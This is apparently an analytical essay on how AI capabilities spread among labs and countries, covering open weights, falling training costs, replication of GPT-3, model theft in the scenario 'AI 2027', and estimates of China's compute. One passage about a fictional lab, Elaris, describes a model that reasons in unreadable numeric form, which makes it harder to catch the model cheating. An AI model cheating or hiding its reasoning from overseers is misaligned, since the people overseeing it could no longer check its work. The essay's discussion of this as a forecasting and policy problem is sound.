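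Compute limits also weaken with time. A ceiling of 10^26 operations is about five times the training compute *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. If Aschenbrenner is right that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, within roughly two years a developer could publish a model under the ceiling that would once have taken 10^27 operations. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would cover more and more harmless models.

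### The case for openness

CFG concludes that open models encourage innovation and prevent concentration of power, as long as society builds strong defences against misuse. In its scenarios, European governments like open models because they can use them in public services without sending sensitive data to a foreign company. The stranded safety researchers in "Diplomacy" illustrate another argument for open models, which is that people can't examine a model they can't access.

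The claim about power is stronger for users than for rival developers. The best open model is often older or smaller than the leader's, and in "Take-off" most businesses don't host one, because a ready-made service is easier. Open models still give them a fallback, which can be very valuable because a supplier's threat to leave is much weaker if the replacement is only slightly worse.

It is more doubtful that openness helps defence. Attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, but defenders then have to fix their systems, while attackers need to find only one that hasn't been fixed. In the early part of "Take-off", most organisations cope with AI-assisted hacking by adopting AI-assisted defences, but two years later many regions can't afford them. In "Decentralised mayhem", small companies end up paying closed developers for protection from open models. FrontierAI's compromise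 with the government includes the better idea of spreading defensive tools before the release, so that defenders get a head start.

The balance between attack and defence is one of the main differences between Pavel and colleagues' two American-led futures. In the first, a coalition of democracies, defence keeps pace with attack and AGI can spread among allies. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control and decides against wide distribution. Even the coalition doesn't rely on published weights. Wide use of AGI gives its societies cheap protection against cyberattacks, while its governments deny the technology to their adversaries.

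This is a serious problem for the argument from defence, because a company that sells access can equip defenders and still cut off an attacker it catches. Supporters of openness can reply that it can also cut off the defenders, as the American firms do to Europe in "Silicon blackmail".

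## Independent replication by rivals

A customer cut off by every supplier can still train its own model. If it can do that soon enough, the leader's security matters less than most scenario authors assume, because the customer doesn't need anything that security protects. It needs to know that a capability is possible, and to have enough published research to work toward it and enough money to train the model.

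### The argument before language models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of the chapter on this question, defines the term as an advantage, in technology and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. History gives little reason to expect one, because in Bostrom's examples the leading project was only a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

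Bostrom thought a short lead in AI might become a very large capability gap because takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could keep accelerating. A project that started the climb slightly later could still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. The size of the gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread and whether a government takes over the leading project.

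The economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 in a series of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Hanson's post "Dreams of Autarky", included in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, argues that forecasters too readily imagine small groups that need nobody else. In his view, progress comes from many modest innovations that leak to others, so a project that trades and copies innovations will beat one that tries to produce them all itself. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to improve its own design is an exception, since each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and so its lead could grow faster than anyone could copy it.

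Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, put numbers on Hanson's side of the argument in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. A small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it will usually sell or lease the technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. For a team with a budget of a billion dollars to outcompete everyone else, he estimated, its productivity would have to rise something like 10,000-fold. (He added in a comment that even this would give it only a modest share of world output.)

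That figure is less reassuring now than it was in 2014, because the leaders in today's scenarios aren't small. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute by August 2027. If research output were proportional to compute, OpenBrain would need to be only four times as productive per chip as everyone else to match their combined output. Christiano compared his team with the whole economy, but the relevant comparison in an AI race is with other AI research. He did acknowledge that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if the world suddenly revalued what that company had. He thought this unlikely, though worth thinking about.

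A leader may not need an abrupt takeoff to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by analogy with historical cases in which a 30-year technological lead let some nations dominate others. If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is worth 30 years at the old pace. If it advances 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months is worth the same. According to a summary of the essay, the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more. Kokotajlo later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake, so its numbers deserve little weight. But the condition about leaks still matters, because faster research helps the leader less if its discoveries also reach followers faster.

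In Bostrom's account of takeoff, the crossover is the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from the system itself. Grace noted in the discussion that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast as the system. Hanson's argument should therefore hold reasonably well up to the crossover, and Yudkowsky's has a chance after it.

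### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how followers catch up without help from the leader. Developers spend money on computing operations and use them to train models. Better chips provide more operations for the same money, and better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

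The savings can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017. Four years later it cost $5, a fall of about 73% a year.

This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leader as much as anyone else. Suppose the cost of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, and a leader spends $810 million to reach capability X for the first time.

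| Year | Cost of reaching X | What the leader's $810 million would have cost in year 0 | Smallest developer that can afford X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $810 million | $810 million | The leader |
| 2 | $90 million | $7.3 billion | A large company |
| 4 | $10 million | $66 billion | A start-up |
| 6 | $1.1 million | $590 billion | A small research group |

A developer with a budget *B* reaches a capability that first cost *C* after ln(*C*/*B*) / ln 3 years. The large company in the table, which can spend a ninth as much as the leader, reaches the leader's year-0 capability after two years, without anyone stealing, selling or publishing a model. It is still behind, because by then the leader has spent another $810 million and has a model that would have cost nine times as much in year 0.

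Leaders also tend to raise their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4. If the leader in the example tripled its budget every year while the large company's budget stayed the same, the company would need three years to match the leader's model from year 1 and five years to match the one from year 3. It would still reach X on the same date. The claims that followers always catch up and that the leader is pulling away can therefore both be right, because the first is about X and the second is about the frontier.

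On some tasks, the leader can't stay ahead because performance reaches a ceiling above which further gains have little value. Followers then gradually catch up. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and a better classifier is hardly worth anything. In a zero-sum contest such as high-speed trading, however, a firm with a tiny advantage may take most of the profits.

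The example also assumes that followers learn the better algorithms as soon as the leader does. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. If followers learned no new algorithms and benefited only from better chips, whose performance per dollar doubles about every two years, the large company would need more than six years instead of two to reach X. Independent replication therefore depends heavily on other people's research being public, or at least easy to rediscover.

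### How long it took to match GPT-3

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is the best-studied case. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced nine models, including GPT-3, to find out who had built something similar and how. DeepMind, a Google laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, with OPT-175B, which appeared after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent collective, had also tried but failed.

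DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, the data and the chips, but Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making language models bigger would bring such predictable gains. They got that insight from OpenAI's paper. Without it and an earlier paper on scaling, he guesses, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

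For everybody else, the main obstacle was the price of compute, followed by the shortage of people who had trained very large models before. Data and algorithmic ideas weren't much of a problem. By Rethink Priorities' estimates, copying GPT-3 became much cheaper within two years:

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
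| All compute, including failed attempts and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell sevenfold, or about 62% a year, close to the two-thirds in the worked example. Much of the drop came from new chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Better public tools and knowledge also helped. These estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-3's final run could be less than half or more than double the true cost.

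Money and skill could partly replace each other. Someone with about $2 million for compute would have needed the kind of talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team would have had room for more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Even so, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or state laboratory had built such a model alone in the first two years. Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu built one together, GLM-130B, which was announced in August 2022 and was probably better than GPT-3.

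Until Meta released OPT-175B, developers mostly got a model of this kind by making small changes to a published method that gave a comparable or better result, which Cottier calls incremental research. After that, they usually downloaded one. He also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which a developer keeps its model private but publishes datasets, software and smaller models that help others build a similar one. OpenAI and DeepMind slowed this a little by delaying publication, by about four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher.

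This is good evidence that followers can catch up without theft, but the study didn't examine theft. Cottier left out espionage and leaks by staff because they didn't seem to have played a part, and he could study only models that somebody had made public. GPT-3 was also unusually easy to replicate, since OpenAI had explained how it worked. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the series, he says he expects his conclusions about the main channels to change for later frontier models. The case still gives a lower bound on how long secrecy delays a follower. If the guess of six months is about right, keeping GPT-3 entirely secret would have delayed followers by that long, perhaps by as much as a year and a half.

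### American rivals in the scenarios

Scenario authors write a lot about China and very little about the leader's domestic competitors, who are the clearest example of independent replication. *AI 2027* puts the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Nobody steals anything for them, and OpenBrain hasn't sold access to Agent-2, its best model in January. They have presumably done most of the work themselves, although gossip may have helped, since OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies that spring.

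This success helps the rivals little. OpenBrain's research multiplier has risen from 3 in January to 10 in June, so a six-month lag now amounts to roughly 30 months of unassisted algorithmic work. The rivals lobby too late for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, and OpenBrain responds to their models with Agent-3-mini, which easily outperforms them. The rivals have reached a fixed capability on schedule but are further from the frontier than before, much like the large company in the worked example.

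In August, DeepCent, which has stolen Agent-2, has about 10% of the world's AI compute and is two months behind OpenBrain. The other American companies have about 50% between them but no stolen model, and they are around six months behind. By these numbers, stolen weights and spies help a follower more than a much larger share of compute divided among several firms. The comparison may somewhat overstate DeepCent's advantage, because the American lag is measured by released models and the companies could have better ones in-house.

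In Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, where two American rivals start only a month behind, replication happens much faster. OpenBrain finds a way for its model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of written text, which lets far more information pass from one step to the next. NeuroMorph quickly does the same. This is easy to believe because the idea was already public. *AI 2027* describes the same breakthrough and cites a Meta paper that implemented a version of it in 2024. The *AI 2027* team guesses that the leading companies hadn't adopted it because the gain was still too small to justify the effort. NeuroMorph would mostly have needed to learn that this had changed.

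A follower can lag by choice as well as for lack of knowledge. The other rival, Elaris, could probably have followed just as quickly but decides not to, because its researchers can't read the new kind of reasoning and find it harder to catch the model cheating, and the company values its reputation for reliability. It sticks with text until the summer, which slows it down, and switches only after NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal states gives it a way to train the new kind of model safely.

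Even so, OpenBrain's lead over both companies is growing by July and August. Their chief executives discuss pooling resources, and the companies merge in October. Hanson would probably have liked this, since the projects that share do better than they would have alone. But they need a merger to stay in the race, and afterwards the President uses emergency powers to sell the merged company most of OpenBrain's compute. In *AI 2027* the White House draws up the opposite plan, to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. Either way, a government can end replication between domestic rivals by deciding who gets the chips, but it has no such easy way to end replication abroad.

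### Using the delay

If a given level of capability will eventually reach almost everyone, trying to stop it permanently is futile, but the years before it arrives are valuable. Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. It starts when a frontier developer first demonstrates a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is cheap enough for people who would misuse it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, partly because restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on those organisations not to fail.

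In the meantime, Pilz and colleagues propose that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to governments. Developers could also use their better models to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. To guard against biological weapons, governments could control laboratory equipment and get companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that knowing how to make a pathogen isn't enough to make one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that such defences will always work. A very capable model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed, and they think governments may have to restrict the spread of capabilities like that.

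In the worked example, the buffer is two years for a large company and six years for a small research group. If one company automates its research, the effect on the buffer depends on whether the discoveries stay within that company.

If the leader's algorithmic advances stay secret, outsiders' costs keep falling at the old rate, and the large company still needs two years to reach X. Later capabilities have even longer adaptation buffers (the time between the leader reaching a capability and others reaching it), because the leader reaches them so early. But at a multiplier of 10, the world has to prepare for ten years' worth of algorithmic progress every year. It can't prepare for capabilities it doesn't know about, so a secret capability's buffer is used up before adaptation starts. In *AI 2027*, the only people who know what Agent-2 can really do are the team itself, OpenBrain's leadership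 and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies. The British government doesn't know, because its AI safety institute's agreement to see models before deployment doesn't cover internal use, which OpenBrain doesn't count as deployment.

Suppose the discoveries leak, or rivals automate their own research soon afterwards, as in Veld's story. If algorithms improve ten times as fast for everyone while chips improve at the usual rate, the large company reaches X in a little over three months instead of two years. Software companies might fix their worst flaws in that time with AI's help, but a parliament or a hospital system almost certainly wouldn't. Even with the government hurrying, OpenBrain's staff need about two months just to get security clearances.

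Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both cases. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and many things can be learned only by trying them in the real world. If they are right, buffers will stay long and their advice is sound. But their advice then depends on a slow takeoff, and falling training costs alone are not enough evidence for one.

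Preparing for widespread misuse also does little to protect against a leader that uses its advantage while it still has it. Officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether the future will have one superintelligence or several, presents a model in which, roughly, the defender is in trouble if its lag behind the attacker plus the time it needs to develop a defence exceeds the time the attacker needs to develop an attack. A defender that is six months behind and needs three months to develop a defence can survive an attack that takes a year to develop, but not one that takes a month.

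The advantage can be economic rather than military. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself, because better AI earns money that pays for more AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article about this work, accepts that DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show followers catching up, but points out that a country can match the leader's models without matching what the leader earns from them. A follower that reaches the same capability two years late may find that customers have already signed long contracts with another supplier.

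Delaying the spread of a model that nobody can control helps only if someone uses the time to work out how to control it. Even if the leader builds such a model and leaves it switched off, training costs keep falling, and Pilz and colleagues expect that someone less careful will eventually be able to train one like it. A pause would have to cover every developer that could afford the training run. In the worked example, that means one company in year 0 and, by year 6, every small research group with a million dollars.

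## Whether a copied model closes the gap without matching compute

A copied model gives followers a capability at once, rather than after the years it takes for training costs to fall, but it doesn't give them the leader's chips. A follower might then catch up for good, because it has the same automated researchers as the leader, or it might fall behind again from a closer starting point, because it has fewer chips to run those researchers and test their ideas. Aschenbrenner thought that the theft of an automated researcher could wipe out any American lead. *AI 2027* predicts that China would still trail.

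### DeepCent six months after the theft

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has put the stolen Agent-2 to work and trained it further by August 2027, but is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent has a research multiplier of 10 and 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and 20% of the compute. DeepCent's overall pace is half of OpenBrain's, mainly because it is short of compute, and new export restrictions are more likely to lengthen the lag than shorten it.

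OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so a lag of two months in August fits. But a multiplier only measures how much faster a project moves than it would without AI. DeepCent has half as many chips, so its research would presumably be slower than OpenBrain's without AI, and a tenfold speedup would still leave it slower than OpenBrain was in June. The imbalance would grow if the White House carried out its plan to give OpenBrain the other American companies' datacentres. OpenBrain would then have 50% of the world's compute, five times DeepCent's share.

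### One theft and a steady leak

A simple model, which none of the scenarios contains, illustrates what a single theft can and can't do. An ordinary month is the progress that human researchers make in a month without AI. The leader advances *a* ordinary months per calendar month, the follower advances *b*, and the capability gap between them is *G* ordinary months.

If a theft sets the capability gap *G* to zero and the follower gets no more help, then after *t* months *G* = (*a* − *b*)*t*, where *a* is the leader's rate of progress and *b* is the follower's. The leader reached the follower's present position *bt*/*a* months after the theft, so its lead in calendar time is *t*(1 − *b*/*a*). A follower progressing at half the leader's pace is therefore three months behind six months after the theft.

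Six months after the theft, DeepCent is only two months behind, mostly because OpenBrain is accelerating. A follower moving at half the leader's pace has covered half the leader's distance, so it trails by the time the leader took to cover the second half. At constant speed, that is three months. But OpenBrain's multiplier rises from about 3 at the time of the theft to 25 in August. If it rises smoothly, OpenBrain covers the second half in the last 1.6 months. If DeepCent instead moves at 40% of OpenBrain's pace, which is the ratio of their multipliers, the lag is 2.1 months. This calculation leaves out the weeks DeepCent needs to get Agent-2 running efficiently, which would lengthen the lag, and the Agent-3 design that its last spy sends home, which would shorten it.

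The theft looks less impressive when the gap is measured in ordinary months of progress. On the same assumptions, OpenBrain makes about 62 ordinary months of progress between February and August, so a follower moving at half that pace ends up 31 behind. Before the theft, DeepCent was perhaps 12 behind (six calendar months, with OpenBrain's multiplier averaging 2), and it is that far behind again within four months of the theft. Without the theft, a DeepCent that stayed six calendar months behind would have been 62 ordinary months behind by August, so the theft halves the August gap but doesn't stop the gap from growing.

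A channel that keeps running, by contrast, leads to a stable gap. Suppose distillation, leaks or published research closes a share *k* of the gap every month. The gap *G* then changes by *a* − *b* − *kG* per month and settles at *G* = (*a* − *b*)/*k*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.125, the follower eventually stays four ordinary months behind, which is also four calendar months.

Suppose both sides automate their research on the same day, so that *a* = 25 and *b* = 10, and the channel still passes on an eighth of the gap each month. The gap then approaches 120 ordinary months, or 4.8 calendar months at the leader's new speed. The capability gap therefore grows thirtyfold in the long run, though the calendar lag hardly changes.

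| Months after the speed-up | Gap with the channel open (ordinary months) | Calendar lag | Gap with the channel closed (ordinary months) | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.2 | 34 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 65 | 2.6 | 94 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 94 | 3.8 | 184 | 7.4 |
| 24 | 114 | 4.6 | 364 | 14.6 |

The gap settles slowly, covering half the remaining distance to 120 in about five and a half months. Closing the channel makes little difference in the first two months, but after a year it has roughly doubled the gap. A leader that stops its leaks just before a takeoff lasting a few months therefore gains little, and would have gained much more by stopping them a year or two earlier.

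The calendar lag also falls at first, from 4 months to about 1, because the follower moves through the same stages faster than the leader did. The follower would therefore seem to be catching up if calendar lag were the only measure.

The constant *k* is the weakest part of the model. If the leader stops releasing its best models, distillation and open release pass on much less, and *k* may fall to zero. Even if releases continue, the follower might not absorb new methods fast enough. When the gap is 120 ordinary months, closing an eighth of it each month means absorbing 15 ordinary months of methods, which is more than the follower's own research produces in that time. Testing and using those methods would take compute, so 4.8 months is probably too short a lag for a follower with few chips.

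### Running the copies and testing their ideas

Running copies of a stolen model as researchers takes only a small part of a leading company's compute. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) keeps the share for running copies at 6% throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% in the first quarter to 35% in the last. Most of the rest goes to training, synthetic training data and paying customers. Dean doesn't raise the 6% share because the company would then have plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments.

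With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent could run as many copies of the model as OpenBrain by using 12% of its compute, leaving slightly less than half as much as OpenBrain has for everything else. The theft therefore gives DeepCent a similar number of AI researchers, but each has about half as much compute for experiments.

Even Chinese chips might be good enough to run the copies. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic for running a model. Dean gives OpenBrain's copies the combined memory speed of about 800,000 H100s in early 2027. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and is the unit in most estimates.) Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At their advertised speeds, these would have the combined memory speed of roughly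 a million H100s. In arithmetic, which matters more for training, they equal only 880,000 H100s, while Dean gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 7 million.

The chips Huawei makes in one year could in theory run about as many copies as OpenBrain does, but they would supply only an eighth of OpenBrain's total compute. This assumes that the state takes every chip and that Huawei's software works as well as Nvidia's, which Epoch AI says it doesn't.

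For work that a stolen model can already do well, the copy closes the gap until the leader uses a better model for the same work. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can look for weaknesses in parallel. A state that stole it could use it for hacking soon after getting it to run, even if the state's AI research then fell behind again.

### How much compute China has

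*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds up every source of chips and estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of a world total of 20 million, close to the 12% that China has in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
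|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, by Nick Corvino, starts from the work that Chinese chips do, such as answering users, ranking videos and training models, and also gives 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Corvino assumes that 20% of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment. His total would be 5.6 million if the share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

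Estimates of smuggling vary even more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling it lists. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. They say explicitly that $510 million worth arrived. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian datacentres, according to Bloomberg, hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Most of the listed allegations remain unproven. Epoch AI also has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and its estimates range from 10% to 80%.

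Renting chips abroad is mostly legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60% to China's own compute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

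Chinese companies seem able to use distant chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take too long to travel, but the Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian datacentres. Rented chips would still be a poor place to keep stolen weights, because many belong to foreign companies, which can cut off a customer. Without rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world's total. Even if the Chinese state merged all of that into one project, the project would have slightly less than the 10% that DeepCent has in the scenario.

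Huawei can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, and it can't get enough of the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

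This makes American decisions about chip sales very important. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker models for China, the last of which, the H20, needed a licence from April 2025. Official Nvidia exports paused, and Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute on paper. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Nvidia has since been preparing to export the more advanced H200. ChinaTalk leaves H200 orders out of its total because their regulatory status was unresolved, but says they could raise it drastically. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that without any exports or smuggling in 2026, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China. It says approving exports of a newer chip, the B30A, would greatly shrink that advantage, because a training cluster built from B30As would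 cost only about 20% more than one built from Nvidia's best chips.

Published ratios differ so much because they compare different things:

| American advantage | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | OpenBrain and DeepCent in August 2027, in *AI 2027* |
| 11 to 1 | The two countries if the United States tightens its controls, in a study that Anthropic cites |
| About 25 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026, from Epoch AI |
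| 31 to 1 | New compute in 2026 without exports or smuggling, from IFP |

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold every year, so new chips can quickly change China's share. If China got only 4% of them, its share of the stock would fall from an eighth to about 8% within a year. He expects it to stay at 12 or 13% through 2027, partly because enforcement of export controls remains poor. DeepCent would have much less compute than in the scenario if enforcement became strict, and might have more if the US government licensed large sales.

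### The case that compute sets the limit

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* responds to readers who thought the scenario underrated China. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China had 15%, and it expects little change through 2027. Despite this fivefold advantage, it forecasts a lag of three to six months, because the American chips are split among many companies, while in the scenario China gathers two-thirds of its share into one project. The leading American company has 15 to 20% of the world's compute, at most twice as much as the Chinese project.

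The forecast therefore depends on a merger that hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek's share at barely 1%. On the American side, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is 7 to 10% each on average, so for OpenBrain to reach 20%, compute would also have to become much more concentrated in less than two years.

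The AI Futures Project argues that talent would do little to make up for China's lack of chips. Even if China had two to four times as many good researchers, they would need compute to test their ideas. In the project's model of research, having 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times as fast. It concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers".

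That conclusion goes too far. If the benefit of extra researchers falls off at a steady rate, so that 1,000 times as many gives 25 times the speed, then four times as many gives about 1.9 times the speed, which would nearly make up for running at half pace. The argument is more convincing for stolen models, because OpenBrain has the same kind of AI researchers and more chips for their experiments.

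Anthropic agrees that better algorithms don't replace compute. It calls them a multiplier of compute, so a lab with more chips gains more from each improvement. The AI Futures Project seems to have less commercial interest in this argument than Anthropic does, and says it would prefer an international agreement to a race.

Even the AI Futures Project expects the United States' compute advantage to be temporary. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays as weak as it was in 2025, or in the late 2030s if enforcement is strict. If automated research arrives in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, it considers China well placed, partly because China can add electricity more easily.

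### The case that a laboratory can stay close with fewer chips

Training a competitive model takes much less compute than a country owns. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China can build competitive ones with less. In ChinaTalk's second estimate, all Chinese training would use about 128,000 H100-equivalents for four months a year, less than 5% of the total stock. The estimate is very rough because Corvino scaled it up from a single figure, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. But 100,000 such chips could do the V3 run in little more than a day.

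Sceptics dispute how cheap DeepSeek's models were. The AI Futures Project notes that early reports gave a training budget of $6 million, while later analysis suggested a cost of about $1.6 billion, because DeepSeek had bought many chips before export controls tightened. The two figures probably measure different things. The smaller one is plausible for a single successful run, since 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour cost $5.6 million. The larger one presumably includes the purchase of the chips. A follower that already knows what to train might need only the smaller amount, while one that has to find out for itself needs the chips for experiments.

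Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because chips can share AI work, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports. Huawei does something like this in its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But matching Nvidia's performance this way takes about twice the area of silicon and memory, according to the AI Futures Project, and Huawei is short of memory. Huang also sells chips, so he benefits if Washington believes that export controls don't work.

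China's disadvantage in compute is clearer after training. RAND argues that a country with less compute tries fewer approaches, supports fewer competing companies and uses AI less widely. A stolen or distilled model doesn't remove any of these limits, so a follower with a model as good as the leader's could still benefit much less from it.

The best evidence for efficiency is that Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having far fewer chips. But very different followers can have the same steady lag. In the simple model above, with the leader at *a* = 1, the lag is four months whenever (1 − *b*)/*k* = 4. Less compute might cut one follower's own research to half the leader's pace, while a strong channel passes on an eighth of the gap every month. Another follower might be efficient enough to work at 90% of the leader's pace and need only a fortieth of the gap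 passed on each month. These two followers would look the same today, but if the channel closed completely, after a year the first would be ten months behind and the second just over five.

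## Which channels explain the lags measured so far

Chinese developers could be staying close to the frontier mainly by copying or mainly by using their chips well. The length of their lag doesn't show which, and is itself uncertain. For one Chinese model from April 2026, the developer's own figures implied a lag of two months, while an American government test put it at eight.

### How far behind the released models are

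Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, it measured the lag by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

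This test favors open models because it counts one as level with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled data sets. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. The average gap of eight points suggests an even longer lag, since the frontier took about seven months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

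Epoch AI's researchers think their figure may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't practise on. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, and bad hosting would make the gap look too big.

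Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Open models had a shorter average lag, probably in part because some of the best open models of those years were American.

The two-month and eight-month figures are both for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran nine benchmarks in five fields and analysed the results with a method from school testing. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half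 the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's reported results put V4 level with models released two months earlier. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 46% against Opus's 63% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, but it committed to these tests before seeing the results.

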